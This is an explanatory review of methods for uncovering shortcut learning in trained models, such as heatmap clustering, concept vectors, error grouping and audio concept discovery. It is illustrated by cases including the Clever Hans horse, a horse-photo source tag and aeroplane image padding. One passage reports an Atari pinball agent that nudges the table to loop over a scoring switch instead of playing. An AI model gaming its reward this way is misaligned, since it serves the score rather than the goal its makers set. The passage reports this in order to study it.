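# Finding shortcuts and learned goals in AI models when nobody knows what to look for

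## What counts as finding something nobody suspected?

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to read, count and do arithmetic, tapping out its answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed in *Clever Hans* (1911) that the horse was watching its questioner for a slight jerk of the head. Machine-learning models do similar things. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans largely by recognising which hospital had made the scan, for example from a metal token in the picture, and combining that with how common pneumonia was at that hospital.

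In both cases the score was good and the obvious explanation for it was wrong. Researchers have since built methods for catching this in a trained model when nobody knows beforehand what to look for. How well those methods work depends a lot on what counts as a discovery, and the horse is a good first case to consider.

In September 1904 a commission that included a circus manager and the director of the Berlin zoo reported that it had found no tricks. It also ruled out "unintentional signs of the kind which are at present familiar". The members had, in effect, considered only cues that trainers already knew about, and the real cue was not one of them. Pfungst began with a broader question, which of the horse's senses mattered. He put large blinders on Hans and ran 102 tests. Hans got 89% of the answers right when it could see the questioner, but only two right in the 35 tests where it certainly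 could not. It also failed when the questioner did not know the answer. Pfungst then watched the questioners closely enough to notice the head movement. He confirmed by experiment that a questioner could make Hans fail by holding back the movement and could control the tapping by making it on purpose.

### Shortcuts, confounds and learned goals

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the task is about. In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed. It had learned to use position, and nothing in the training data showed that the task was about shape.

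Whether a cue is a shortcut depends on what people want the model to do. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates this with a classifier that sorts birds into waterbirds and landbirds. Water in the background is a shortcut if the task is to judge the bird, but good evidence if the task is to judge the habitat. An algorithm can at best show what a model relies on, and a person still has to decide whether the model should rely on it.

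A confound is the property of the data that makes a shortcut work, such as the fixed corners in the star pictures or the different pneumonia rates at different hospitals. Some confounds exist in the world (waterbirds spend their time near water), and others arise when people collect the data, as when only one class of pictures carries a photographer's signature. In many machine-learning papers, "confounder" means the shortcut itself, while in causal inference it means a common cause of two things that vary together.

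A learned goal is an outcome that a model's behaviour tends to bring about across varied situations, whether or not its makers intended it. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, came across something close to one in a network that had learned to play Atari Pinball. The network moved the ball next to a high-scoring switch, then nudged the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over the switch indefinitely, without ever using the flippers. Repeatedly triggering the switch is an outcome of the network's behaviour, whereas a shortcut is a part of the input that a model's answer depends on. However, behaviour in one pinball game can only suggest a learned goal, because a learned goal has to hold across varied situations.

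### Activations and attributions

A neural network takes in pixels or tokens (words and pieces of words) and outputs a classification or the next token. It computes in layers, each of which turns the list of numbers from the layer before it into a new list. An activation is the list that one layer produces for one input or one token. The numbers are unlabeled, but inputs that the network treats alike tend to produce similar activations, so an investigator can compare activations, group them and look for directions along which they vary.

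An attribution goes back to the input instead. It is a score for each part of the input saying how much that part contributed to the output. In the method that Lapuschkin and colleagues use, layer-wise relevance propagation, the computation runs backwards from the output and shares it out among the pixels so that the shares add up:

$$\sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's score for a class such as "ship", and $R_p$ is the share of that score assigned to pixel $p$. Colouring each pixel by its share gives a heatmap. The heat is on the sails in one photograph and on the wheelhouse in another. A heatmap shows where the evidence was, but not which feature the network responded to there. Heat on an elephant's flank could come from a response to the outline, the colour or the texture of the skin.

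### Testing for a concept on a list

The most direct way to examine activations is to choose a concept first. An investigator labels inputs by whether the concept is present, then trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from a layer's activations. If the probe works on new inputs, that layer carries the information, though the model may not use it.

Concept activation vectors, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced, add a measure of use. Suppose the concept is "striped" and the question is whether it matters to a network's recognition of zebras. The investigator collects pictures of striped things (30 sufficed in some experiments) and a batch of random pictures, records the activations of both at layer $l$, and trains a linear classifier to separate them. The vector $v$ perpendicular to the boundary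 points towards "more striped". The sensitivity of the zebra score $h$ to stripes, for a picture $x$ with activation $f_l(x)$, is then

$$S(x) = \nabla h(f_l(x)) \cdot v$$

that is, how fast the zebra score rises as the activation moves a little way along $v$. The final result is the fraction of zebra pictures for which $S$ is positive. Since any two piles of pictures yield some vector or other, Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from one half.

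This careful work produces a number for the word "striped". Testing fifty concepts produces fifty numbers, but a cue that nobody listed gets none, and the output doesn't show that it is missing. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of efforts to work out how neural networks compute what they do, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write that probing "can only identify concepts that we were already looking for".

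If the right concept isn't on the list, a method may pick a wrong one that is, which is worse than finding nothing. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) labelled 123 neurons in a scene-classification network twice, using a different collection of labelled images each time. The method gave each neuron the best-matching concept from the collection. Although the network hadn't changed, 60 neurons got very different labels, including one that was labelled "pool-table" with one collection and "horse" with the other.

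The larger collection that both of these came from has labels for more than 1,190 concepts, and language models can now propose others. But a concept still has to occur to an expert or a language model before anyone can test for it, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. They make a useful distinction between tasks where the concept is an input and tasks where it is an output. For the second kind, they propose the sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large dictionary of directions from activations without a list of concepts to guide it.

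### Searching without a list

Methods that search without a list differ a great deal in their machinery, but they share four steps:

1. Choose what to describe: heatmaps, activations, or the inputs on which the model makes errors.
2. Group these items, or score them, by some rule that does not mention any particular concept.
3. Have a person or a language model look at the result and name what the members of a group share.
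4. Test the name by intervention: change the thing named and see whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted.

In a recent example, *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026), Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues took a classifier of waterbirds and landbirds, cut patches out of the pictures it had assigned to each class, and recorded the activations. They then used a factorisation to approximate each activation as a sum of ten recurring patterns, which can add to one another but never cancel.

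To score the patterns, the researchers took each picture the classifier got wrong, computed a change to the activation that would push the classifier towards the right answer, and noted which patterns this correction switched on or off. A waterbird that the classifier missed presumably has a waterbird's body already, so a pattern that the correction adds is suspect. A pattern that the correction removes from a landbird mistaken for a waterbird is also suspect. The high-scoring patterns responded mostly to background, such as open sea. When the researchers suppressed the top-ranked patterns, accuracy on the classifier's worst group of pictures rose by up to 17.9 percentage points.

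Interventions can be much cruder than that. To test whether a classifier relied on a photographer's tag in horse pictures, Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out, and also pasted it onto a picture of a car.

### The name still comes from somebody's head

Grouping and scoring don't require a guess about the answer, but naming does. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested naming by itself. They used two algorithms to group a model's errors by how alike they looked, then showed 40 of these groups, along with some random sets of errors for comparison, to 15 people, who wrote where they thought the model was failing. The researchers then found new photographs that fitted each of the 180 descriptions and measured whether the model did worse on them.

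People were right more often with the algorithms' groups than with the random ones, but different people often named the same group differently. The number of pictures in a group that fitted a person's description had no significant association with whether the description was correct. The missing association is the more troubling result, even from a study of fifteen people, because investigators are likely to stop looking once they see a group with an obvious theme.

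Activations have the same problem. The standard way to name a direction is to look at the inputs that activate it most, but Sharkey and colleagues warn that this depends on the interpreter's existing beliefs. They cite an experiment in which annotators gave the same directions in a language model very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from. They also note that arbitrarily chosen directions often get plausible names. Using a language model to name directions makes it practical to label thousands of them, but it replaces the interpreter's biases with the model's, and each name is still a guess until an intervention supports it.

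So the third step also depends, in a way, on a list of cues, the ones in the interpreter's vocabulary. But if a cue is missing from that vocabulary, the investigator at least has a group of pictures that nobody can explain, whereas a probe shows nothing for a cue that isn't on its list.

### Three grades of evidence

Suppose researchers use a method to name a shortcut or learned goal in a model, and an intervention then supports that name. What we can conclude about the method depends on who knew what beforehand.

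A finding is *planted* if the experimenters put it there, for example by tinting the digits in a training set, and then checked whether the method found it. It is *already known* if the people running the method didn't plant it but researchers had already described it. It is a *surprise* if it was news to the people who ran the method. The photographer's tag was already known when Lapuschkin and colleagues tried their clustering method on the horse pictures, because researchers had found it by reading individual heatmaps. They then used the same method on another network and found a surprise: it recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding at the edges of the images, which they had missed when they went through the heatmaps by hand.

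A surprising finding can involve a familiar concept. Peng and colleagues count a concept as unknown if the researcher could not have named it in advance as the answer to the question at hand. Readers have to take the investigators' word for what they expected, and a surprising finding doesn't show how many things they missed.

Rediscovering a known result is a weaker compromise now that language models do some of the investigating. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reports that scoring such systems on whether they replicate published findings can hide that they have memorised the earlier analysis. If the published explanation is incomplete, this scoring also penalises a better answer.

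Most benchmarks consist of planted cues because scoring needs an answer key. We can't say that a method found eight out of ten shortcuts unless we know all ten. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* therefore asks for datasets that document the shortcuts they contain, and the easiest way to document a shortcut is to build it in. Johnson and colleagues write that methods that group errors keep getting credit for rediscovering the same annotated errors, because nobody has the full set.

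Vitry and colleagues tested their method on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The task is to identify blond hair, and the annotated shortcut is gender, which was already known to correlate with hair colour in the original photographs. The patterns the method flagged correlated only weakly with gender, never above 0.4, yet suppressing the top-ranked ones raised accuracy by up to 10.4 points on the group where the model did worst. The researchers suspect that their factorisation has trouble capturing a concept as high-level as gender. Some of the patterns might also reflect a real cue that nobody annotated. The benchmark cannot distinguish between these explanations because gender is the only shortcut in its answer key.

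## How does clustering a model's explanations reveal its decision strategies?

A single heatmap can show that a classifier relied on a photographer's tag, but only if somebody opens the right one. The horse pictures come from PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard image classification benchmark of 9,963 photographs, and few people would read that many heatmaps attentively. Lapuschkin and colleagues proposed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) so that people could read fewer of them. It groups similar heatmaps, and a person then looks at a few from each group. This assumes that a classifier produces similar heatmaps for pictures on which it decides in the same way.

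### Sharing out the score

The heatmaps come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which applies one rule over and over, from the output layer down. A neuron is a single entry in a layer's activation. Suppose neuron $j$ already has a relevance $R_j$. Write $z_{ij}$ for what neuron $i$ in the layer below contributed to it, which is usually the value of neuron $i$ times the weight on the connection. Neuron $i$ then receives

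$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}} R_j$$

If a neuron with relevance 6 got contributions of 2 and 1 from two neurons below it, those two receive relevance 4 and 2. The fractions for each neuron $j$ add up to one, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. This conservation rule makes the pixels' shares add up to $f(x)$.

The method has several variants. One counts only positive contributions, and another adds a small constant to the denominator to keep the division stable. Some older classifiers compute statistics over whole patches of a picture, so the method has no connections to individual pixels to follow. It instead spreads the relevance evenly over each patch, which makes the heatmap blurrier.

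The gradient, a common alternative to relevance, measures how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared the two on a network that played the Atari game Breakout. The gradient was strongest around the ball, where moving the ball would have changed the prediction most. The relevance was on the ball itself, so relevance is more useful for sorting decisions by what they were based on.

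### Sorting the heatmaps

SpRAy analyzes one class at a time, such as all the horse pictures. It computes a heatmap for each picture, then shrinks every heatmap to the same small grid by adding up the relevance inside each cell. This makes tall and wide pictures comparable and speeds up the later steps. The 2019 study used a 20 by 20 grid, but grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50 gave much the same results.

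The shrunken heatmaps then become a graph, with one point per heatmap and a link of weight $w_{ij}$ between heatmaps $i$ and $j$. Lapuschkin and colleagues set the weight to 1 if either heatmap was among the other's nearest neighbours and to 0 otherwise, though graded similarities work too. The weights of all the links at heatmap $i$ add up to its degree $d_i$. With the weights in a matrix $W$ and the degrees on the diagonal of a matrix $D$, the graph Laplacian and its normalised form are

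$$L = D - W, \qquad L_{\text{sym}} = I - D^{-1/2} W D^{-1/2}$$

To see why this matrix helps, give every heatmap a number $y_i$. Then

$$y^\top L\, y = \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,(y_i - y_j)^2$$

which is small when linked heatmaps have nearly equal numbers. Giving every heatmap the same number makes the sum zero, so the smallest eigenvalue is always zero. If the heatmaps form two groups with no links between them, giving 1 to one group and −1 to the other also makes it zero, and a second eigenvalue of zero appears. Real groups usually have some weak links between them. There are then a few eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump, called the eigengap, and the number of eigenvalues before the jump is an estimate of the number of groups.

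Take six heatmaps. In three of them the heat is on the animal, and in the other three it is in the bottom left corner. Let the similarity be 1 within a group and 0.05 across groups, and set each heatmap's similarity to itself to zero. Every heatmap then has degree $1 + 1 + 3 \times 0.05 = 2.15$, so the normalised Laplacian is simply $I - W/2.15$. Its eigenvalues come from three kinds of pattern:

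| Numbers given to the six heatmaps | $W$ multiplies them by | Eigenvalue of $L_{\text{sym}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| The same number for all six | 2.15 | $1 - 2.15/2.15 = 0$ |
| 1 for one group, −1 for the other | $2 - 0.15 = 1.85$ | $1 - 1.85/2.15 \approx 0.14$ |
| Numbers that differ inside a group and sum to zero there (four independent patterns) | −1 | $1 + 1/2.15 \approx 1.47$, four times |

The eigenvalues, in increasing order, are 0, 0.14, and then 1.47 four times. The biggest jump comes after the second eigenvalue, which indicates two strategies. If the similarity across groups were 0.5 instead, the eigenvalues would be 0, 0.86, and then 1.29 four times. The biggest jump would then come after the first eigenvalue, which would suggest a single group even though there would still be two strategies.

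The patterns behind the small eigenvalues also show which group each heatmap belongs to. In this example, the heatmaps in one group have the value 1 and those in the other have −1. With more groups, each heatmap gets a short list of coordinates, one from each of the first few patterns, and an ordinary clustering algorithm can group the heatmaps by these coordinates. Researchers usually also draw a two-dimensional map of the heatmaps with t-SNE, an algorithm that places similar items close together. A person then looks at some pictures from each cluster and tries to work out what they have in common.

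### Four ways to recognise a horse

Lapuschkin and colleagues ran SpRAy on two classifiers, both small and dated by today's standards. One was a neural network trained first on a much larger photo collection and then on PASCAL VOC. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the local texture in several regions of a picture and feeds the summary to a linear classifier. They recognised horses almost equally well, with average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector model, so the scores gave no reason to suspect either.

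The heatmaps of the Fisher vector model fell into four groups:

- a horse with its rider
- a source tag in upright pictures
- a source tag in wide pictures
- hurdles and other surroundings of show jumping

About a fifth of the horse pictures carried the tag, and those pictures came from the same online collection. The tag probably produced two clusters because its position on the shrunken grid depends on the picture's shape. SpRAy compares where the heat is without identifying the tag, so one shortcut can easily appear as two strategies.

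The network's heatmaps didn't split up like this, and neither did the photographs. In both, the largest jump in the eigenvalues came after the first eigenvalue. Two tagged photographs needn't look alike, because a tag covers very few pixels, but their heatmaps look alike if the model based its decisions on the tag.

In the cut-and-paste test mentioned earlier, removing the tag stopped the Fisher vector model from recognising the horse but hardly changed the network's output. When the tag was added to an image of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector model classified the car as a horse. This is good evidence that the model used the tag, but a weaker test of SpRAy, because the tag was already known.

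On pictures with hurdles, the heatmaps showed a difference between the two models that their scores did not. Both models recognised more of the horses in these pictures, but only the Fisher vector model had heat on the hurdles. The network's heat was on the horse and the rider's knees. Photographers tend to take jumping horses from the front, so pictures with hurdles often show the horse in a tall, narrow pose, which could explain the network's better results. Nobody cut the hurdles out of the pictures to test this, so the heatmaps are the only evidence that the models differed in this way.

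### The padding around the aeroplanes

The most important result of the 2019 study concerns the neural network, which until then had seemed the more reliable of the two models. Its heatmaps for aeroplanes had unusually large gaps between several of the smallest eigenvalues, and the map showed a small, separate cluster in which the heat lay along the top and bottom edges of the pictures.

The researchers had created the edges themselves. The network accepts only square pictures, so they had shrunk each photograph to 256 pixels on its longer side and filled the empty strips by repeating the pixels at the border. A wide photograph gets strips at the top and bottom, which are usually flat blue if it shows a plane in flight. The network had learned to treat these strips as evidence of an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

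Clustering the photographs wouldn't have exposed it either. They did separate into planes against a clear sky and planes on the ground, but that is an ordinary difference between pictures of planes and doesn't show that the network uses the border.

To test the explanation, the researchers filled the strips in other ways and compared the aeroplane score with the score for the original padding. On aeroplane pictures, every alternative lowered the average score. Random noise lowered it most, although the heat in the middle of the pictures stayed almost the same. A plain sky blue lowered it less than a random plain colour did. On pictures without aeroplanes, a suitable plain colour gave a higher aeroplane score than noise, mirrored content or cropping. Plain strips had a larger effect at the top and bottom of the wide pictures in this group (about 3,800) than at the sides of the upright ones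 (about 900). This makes sense, since someone photographing a plane in the air points the camera upwards, which leaves only sky at the top and bottom.

The padding finding is therefore both surprising and well supported, and it is stronger evidence for clustering than the horse tag. But the padding had a fairly mild effect on the network's decisions, since most of the relevance for aeroplanes was on the planes. The researchers could also name the cluster more easily because they had written the padding code themselves. Somebody who had downloaded the finished network might have found a group of heatmaps with hot edges and not known what caused them. We also can't tell from the study how many shortcuts in the same network failed to form a cluster.

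### Ranking a thousand classes

With 20 classes a person can compare the eigenvalues by eye. ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, has a thousand classes, and Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, extended SpRAy so that people know where to start. For each class they cluster the heatmaps in several ways, for example into different numbers of groups, and give every clustering $C$ a separability score $R(C)$. The score is high when the centres of the groups lie far apart compared with the spread inside each group. The class then gets the average over its set of clusterings $\mathbb{K}$:

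$$\tau = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{K}|} \sum_{C \in \mathbb{K}} R(C)$$

A person goes through the classes from the highest $\tau$ down. One shortcut found this way was a logo in pictures of garbage trucks.

The ranking favours shortcuts that affect only part of a class. If every horse picture had carried the tag in the same corner, all the heatmaps would have looked alike, $\tau$ would have been low, and the horses would have ended up far down the list. A widespread shortcut can still surface if its heatmaps vary enough. The Fisher vector model recognised nearly all the boats in PASCAL VOC by the water at the bottom of the picture, but one or two smaller groups of heatmaps stood apart from the main one. When Lapuschkin and colleagues ranked the 20 classes by how small the second eigenvalue was, the boats came second, after the horses, so they looked more closely and found the reliance on water.

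Anders and colleagues also argue that natural shortcuts are harder to detect than backdoors, where an attacker adds a trigger to training pictures and changes their labels. A picture with a backdoor often doesn't belong in its labelled class, so it can stand out as an outlier. A horse picture with a tag still shows a horse, so the model has good evidence for the right answer besides the tag.

Once a cluster has a name, its pictures can serve as examples for removing the shortcut. Anders and colleagues use them to compute a concept activation vector for the cue, scaled to a direction $v$ of length one. They then replace each activation $a$ with

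$$a' = (I - vv^\top)\,a + vv^\top z$$

where $z$ is the average activation of pictures without the cue. This keeps everything perpendicular to $v$ and sets the part along $v$ to its usual value for a clean picture. It requires no retraining, but it assumes that nothing else the model needs lies along $v$. Their alternative is to add the cue to pictures of other classes and continue training, so that the cue stops predicting the answer.

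### Models that have no classes

Many models are now built on a network that somebody else trained without task labels. Such a network turns a picture into an activation. It has no score for "horse" to divide among the pixels, but it represents some pictures as similar to each other. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, explained that similarity. For each entry of the two pictures' activations, their method computes a heatmap for each picture, then multiplies the relevance of each patch in one by the relevance of each patch in the other. The sum over all entries shows which pairs of patches made the two pictures similar.

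They applied this to PubMedCLIP, a network trained on medical images and their captions, and built a COVID-19 detector on top of it. The detector reached 88.6% accuracy, with both classes weighted equally. But in the more varied of its two image sources, it wrongly reported COVID-19 for 40% of the images from patients without it. The explanations showed that PubMedCLIP represented COVID-19 patients' X-rays as similar partly because of text printed on the images.

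CLIP, a general network trained on pictures and captions from the internet, treated two pictures of garbage trucks as similar because of a logo in the corner. When Kauffmann and colleagues put the logo on every truck picture, the accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. Removing the parts of an early layer that responded most to text restored the accuracy to 85.0%.

These results matter because any model built on such a network can inherit its shortcut. They are less informative about clustering, because Kauffmann and colleagues did not use it. The researchers looked at explanations for pairs of pictures, and somebody still had to choose the pairs. The logo was already known from the work on ImageNet, although its effect on CLIP was new.

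### When the cue is rare or hard to locate

Several methods for correcting a shortcut require labels showing which training pictures contain it. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested whether SpRAy could supply these labels. They used five collections of pictures, four of them in two versions that differed in how the shortcut was distributed. In the versions they constructed, each rare group where the shortcut gives the wrong answer had only 10 of 1,000 pictures. They knew the intended shortcut in every case.

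| Task | Intended shortcut | Usable labels from SpRAy | Correct labels, worst to best group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark or bright small square | Brightness of the background | Both versions | 82% to 100% |
| Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark | One version of two | 20% to 99% |
| Blond or not | Gender | Neither version | – |
| Tissue with or without cancer | Colour cast of the hospital's images | One version of two | 65% to 100% |
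| Early or growing ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle | The only version | 63% to 97% |

The watermark result is disappointing, given that the original success was finding a tag in the corner. That tag was either present or absent, whereas the watermark was in every picture and varied only in opacity, so the heatmaps changed gradually. There were also very few pictures that combined a faint watermark with a smile or a bold one with a straight face. Gender was even harder, because a network can infer it from hair, chin, eyebrows or make-up, and the heatmap may highlight any of these.

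Even the successes required a lot of human intervention. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, so Delzer and Bender drew the boundaries by hand on two-dimensional maps. They also tried many settings, and the best layer varied. For the squares, attributions at a middle layer separated the groups better than attributions near the output. Choosing a layer is much easier when you know which separation you want, and Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who didn't know the shortcut could have got the same results.

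Poor labels then weakened the corrections. One method penalises a network for responding to the shortcut. For the smiling faces, it raised average accuracy across the groups from 51.3% to 68.7% with the true labels, but only to 57.0% with SpRAy's. Another method, which needs no such labels, reached 79.6%. It generates altered pictures that change the classifier's answer, and a teacher judges whether the right answer changed too. In these experiments, the teacher was a network trained on balanced data, used in place of a human expert.

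Two of SpRAy's failures may have exposed other shortcuts. It grouped tissue images that had a black bar across them instead of separating the images by the hospitals' colour casts. In the blond-hair task, it often grouped faces by background colour. Both cues may have become linked to the class by chance when the researchers selected the pictures. Delzer and Bender had no labels for either cue, so they did not test whether the networks relied on them. These clusters count as errors in a study of correction methods, but someone searching for unknown shortcuts would want to see them.

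Judging by these and the earlier results, clustering works only when a strategy recurs in enough pictures to form a group and its cue produces a consistent pattern in the explanation. The pattern can be consistent because the cue stays in one place, like the tag and the padding, or because it has a stable form in the attributions at some layer. Delzer and Bender found that heatmaps that looked clear to a person did not always cluster well, while some poor-looking ones did. Clustering depended on whether the attributions agreed within a group and differed between groups.

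### Grouping descriptions instead of heatmaps

The problem of place is obvious in audio, because laughter can occur anywhere in a recording. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) avoid this problem by turning the explanations into words before grouping them. They divide a recording into tenth-of-a-second pieces and estimate each piece's importance by masking different pieces and recording how the classifier's output changes. They then silence all but the most important tenth of the pieces. Six audio-language models, which take sound as input and produce text, describe what is left.

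A language model reads the descriptions of 30 recordings from a class and proposes five concepts that recur in that class but not in others. It does this separately for each of the six audio models. A concept is kept if it appears in at least three of the six sets.

The researchers planted five correlations by choosing recordings in which two sounds occur together: applause with laughter, dogs with clocks, birds with wind, cars with male speech, and liquids with female speech. They trained one classifier on each set and another on a set without the extra sound. To check which shortcuts the classifiers had learned, they tested them on recordings without the extra sound. Recall, averaged over the target class and everything else, fell significantly in four cases, with the largest drop for liquids, from 0.85 to 0.58. It did not fall for dogs, so that classifier had not learned to use clocks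 as a shortcut.

The method clearly named three of the four learned shortcuts, as "laughter", "male speech" and "speaking". It described the fourth, wind, only as "continuous sound". One of the six audio models had produced "wind", but the others hadn't, so the rule meant to filter out mistakes also removed the right word. A person could still have identified the wind by listening to the recordings.

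Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms, meaning that if a classifier had not learned to use a planted sound, that sound did not appear among its concepts. This does not rule out other misleading concepts. For the applause classifier trained without laughter, four of the six audio models agreed on "beep" and only three on "applause". The beep was probably music that the silencing had cut into short pieces. "Crowd noise" also appeared, and 21 of the 30 applause recordings had crowd-related labels. The researchers present crowd noise as an example of an unexpected shortcut, but they did not remove it to see whether the classifier needed it.

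## Do explanations help when the user does not know what to look for?

The tag in a horse picture's heatmap is easy to spot once somebody has mentioned it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations still help without that hint. They imagine an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that the model relies on a hospital's tag, and she has to judge from the explanations whether something is wrong.

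### Models with a verified flaw

The researchers used hand X-rays sorted into five stages of development, knee X-rays sorted into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They planted one of three cues in the training pictures of a single class: a hospital's text tag, a pair of vertical stripes, or a blur over the background. People can easily see the tag and the stripes, but the blur is subtle enough that the researchers call it non-visible.

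A model doesn't always learn a planted cue, so they measured how much each model relied on it. They took pictures that lacked the cue $c$ and that the model $f$ did not assign to the cue's class $j$, added the cue, and counted how many moved into that class:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x \text{ with } c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

A model counted as flawed if its score was above 0.85, and as clean if its score was below 0.1 for all three cues and every class. So if an explanation of a flawed model doesn't show the cue, the explanation is at fault.

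They tested three kinds of explanation:

- **Heatmaps.** All four versions start from the gradient. One is the plain gradient, and SmoothGrad averages it over 50 noisy copies of the picture. Integrated gradients adds it up along a path from a black image to the picture. Guided backpropagation discards negative values on the way back through the network.
- **Concept activation vectors.** For the hand X-rays, the concepts were the six regions that a radiologist inspects to judge bone age, such as the wrist and the finger joints, plus the planted cues.
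- **Rankings of training pictures.** These estimate how much the error on a test picture $x_t$ would change if a training picture $x_i$ counted slightly more:

$$I(x_t, x_i) = -\nabla_\theta \ell(x_t)^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\theta \ell(x_i)$$

Here $\ell$ is the error on one picture, $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $H$ describes how the training error curves around them. This is hard to compute for a deep network, so the researchers computed it for a simpler linear model trained to imitate the network.

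### Missing a cue that the model uses

To score the heatmaps, Adebayo and colleagues used a standard measure of how similar two images look. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and above 0.75 high. These are the results for the hand X-rays, with guided backpropagation listed separately because it behaved differently:

| Heatmaps compared | Desired score | Tag: three methods | Tag: guided | Blur: three methods | Blur: guided |
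|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed model on pictures with the cue, against an ideal map showing only the cue | High | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Flawed against clean model, on pictures without the cue | Low | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
| Flawed against clean model, on pictures with the cue | Low | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |

The first row covers an investigator who already suspects the cue and has chosen pictures that contain it. In that case, heatmaps work reasonably well for the tag but poorly for the blur.

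The second row is closer to the engineer's situation. She has only ordinary pictures, so she can detect a flawed model only if its heatmaps look different from a clean model's. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps do not reveal the tag in this case. That seems right for guided backpropagation, but the other three methods did produce different heatmaps for the two models, since their scores of 0.35 to 0.39 are only weak similarity by the paper's own rule. The scores would be easier to interpret next to the same comparison between two clean models, whose heatmaps also differ somewhat. The engineer has no clean model for comparison, so she would have to notice that a heatmap of an untagged hand looked odd by itself.

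Concept activation vectors detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, but not the blur. Predictably, when the researchers tested only ordinary medical concepts, such as wrists and finger joints, they found no significant difference between the scores of flawed and clean models.

The training-picture rankings were misleading. If the test picture has a tag, the top-ranked training pictures tend to have one too, which helps someone who thought to choose a tagged picture. But a common quality check for these rankings is the share of top-ranked pictures from the test picture's own class. This share went up in the flawed models, so an engineer who relied on it would have trusted those models more.

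### Indicating a cue that the model does not use

An explanation can also point to a cue that the model ignores. To test for such false alarms, the researchers gave clean models tagged pictures and compared the heatmaps with the ideal map for a flawed model, which highlights only the tag. The similarity should have been low, but it was above 0.4 for every method and task, and between 0.73 and 0.81 for the dog breeds. Some of this may be an artefact of the measure, since mostly blank maps match wherever both are blank. But the clean models' heatmaps also looked moderately similar to the flawed models' heatmaps of the same pictures (last row of the table).

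Guided backpropagation was the best method at showing a known tag and, on the hand and knee X-rays, the worst for false alarms. Both results could occur because it highlights conspicuous objects whether or not the model uses them. Earlier studies had found that methods of this type depend very little on the network's upper layers, where much of the decision is made. A method that highlights any conspicuous object will do very well in a test where the model really uses that object, which is a good reason to include clean models in such tests.

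An investigator who misses a cue may approve a flawed model. A false alarm may lead her to spend time fixing a shortcut the model never learned, or to stop searching before she finds the real one. False alarms are easier to correct, because she can test a cue she has named by adding it to other pictures and seeing whether the model's answers change. Concept activation vectors raised fewer false alarms than heatmaps in this study, but an investigator has to name the cue before she can use them.

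### What people made of the explanations

Similarity scores can't show what a person would conclude, so Adebayo and colleagues also recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The participants saw a dog-breed model's predictions, with or without explanations, and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend it for use. The researchers warned only some of them about possible spurious cues. The median ratings were:

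| Explanation shown | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the people who were warned and saw concept scores clearly rejected the flawed model. Among people who received no warning, those who saw heatmaps or concept scores still rated the flawed model a point lower than the clean one, while those who saw only predictions rated both models 4. This difference looks like mild suspicion, and it probably wouldn't stop a hospital from using the model.

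Other user studies have had mixed results. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) asked 240 people to identify which attributes of artificial pictures a biased model relied on. People who saw concept-based explanations did worse than people who only compared pictures and predictions. People who saw counterfactual explanations, which alter a picture until the model changes its answer, did about as well overall as the comparison-only group and better on some attributes.

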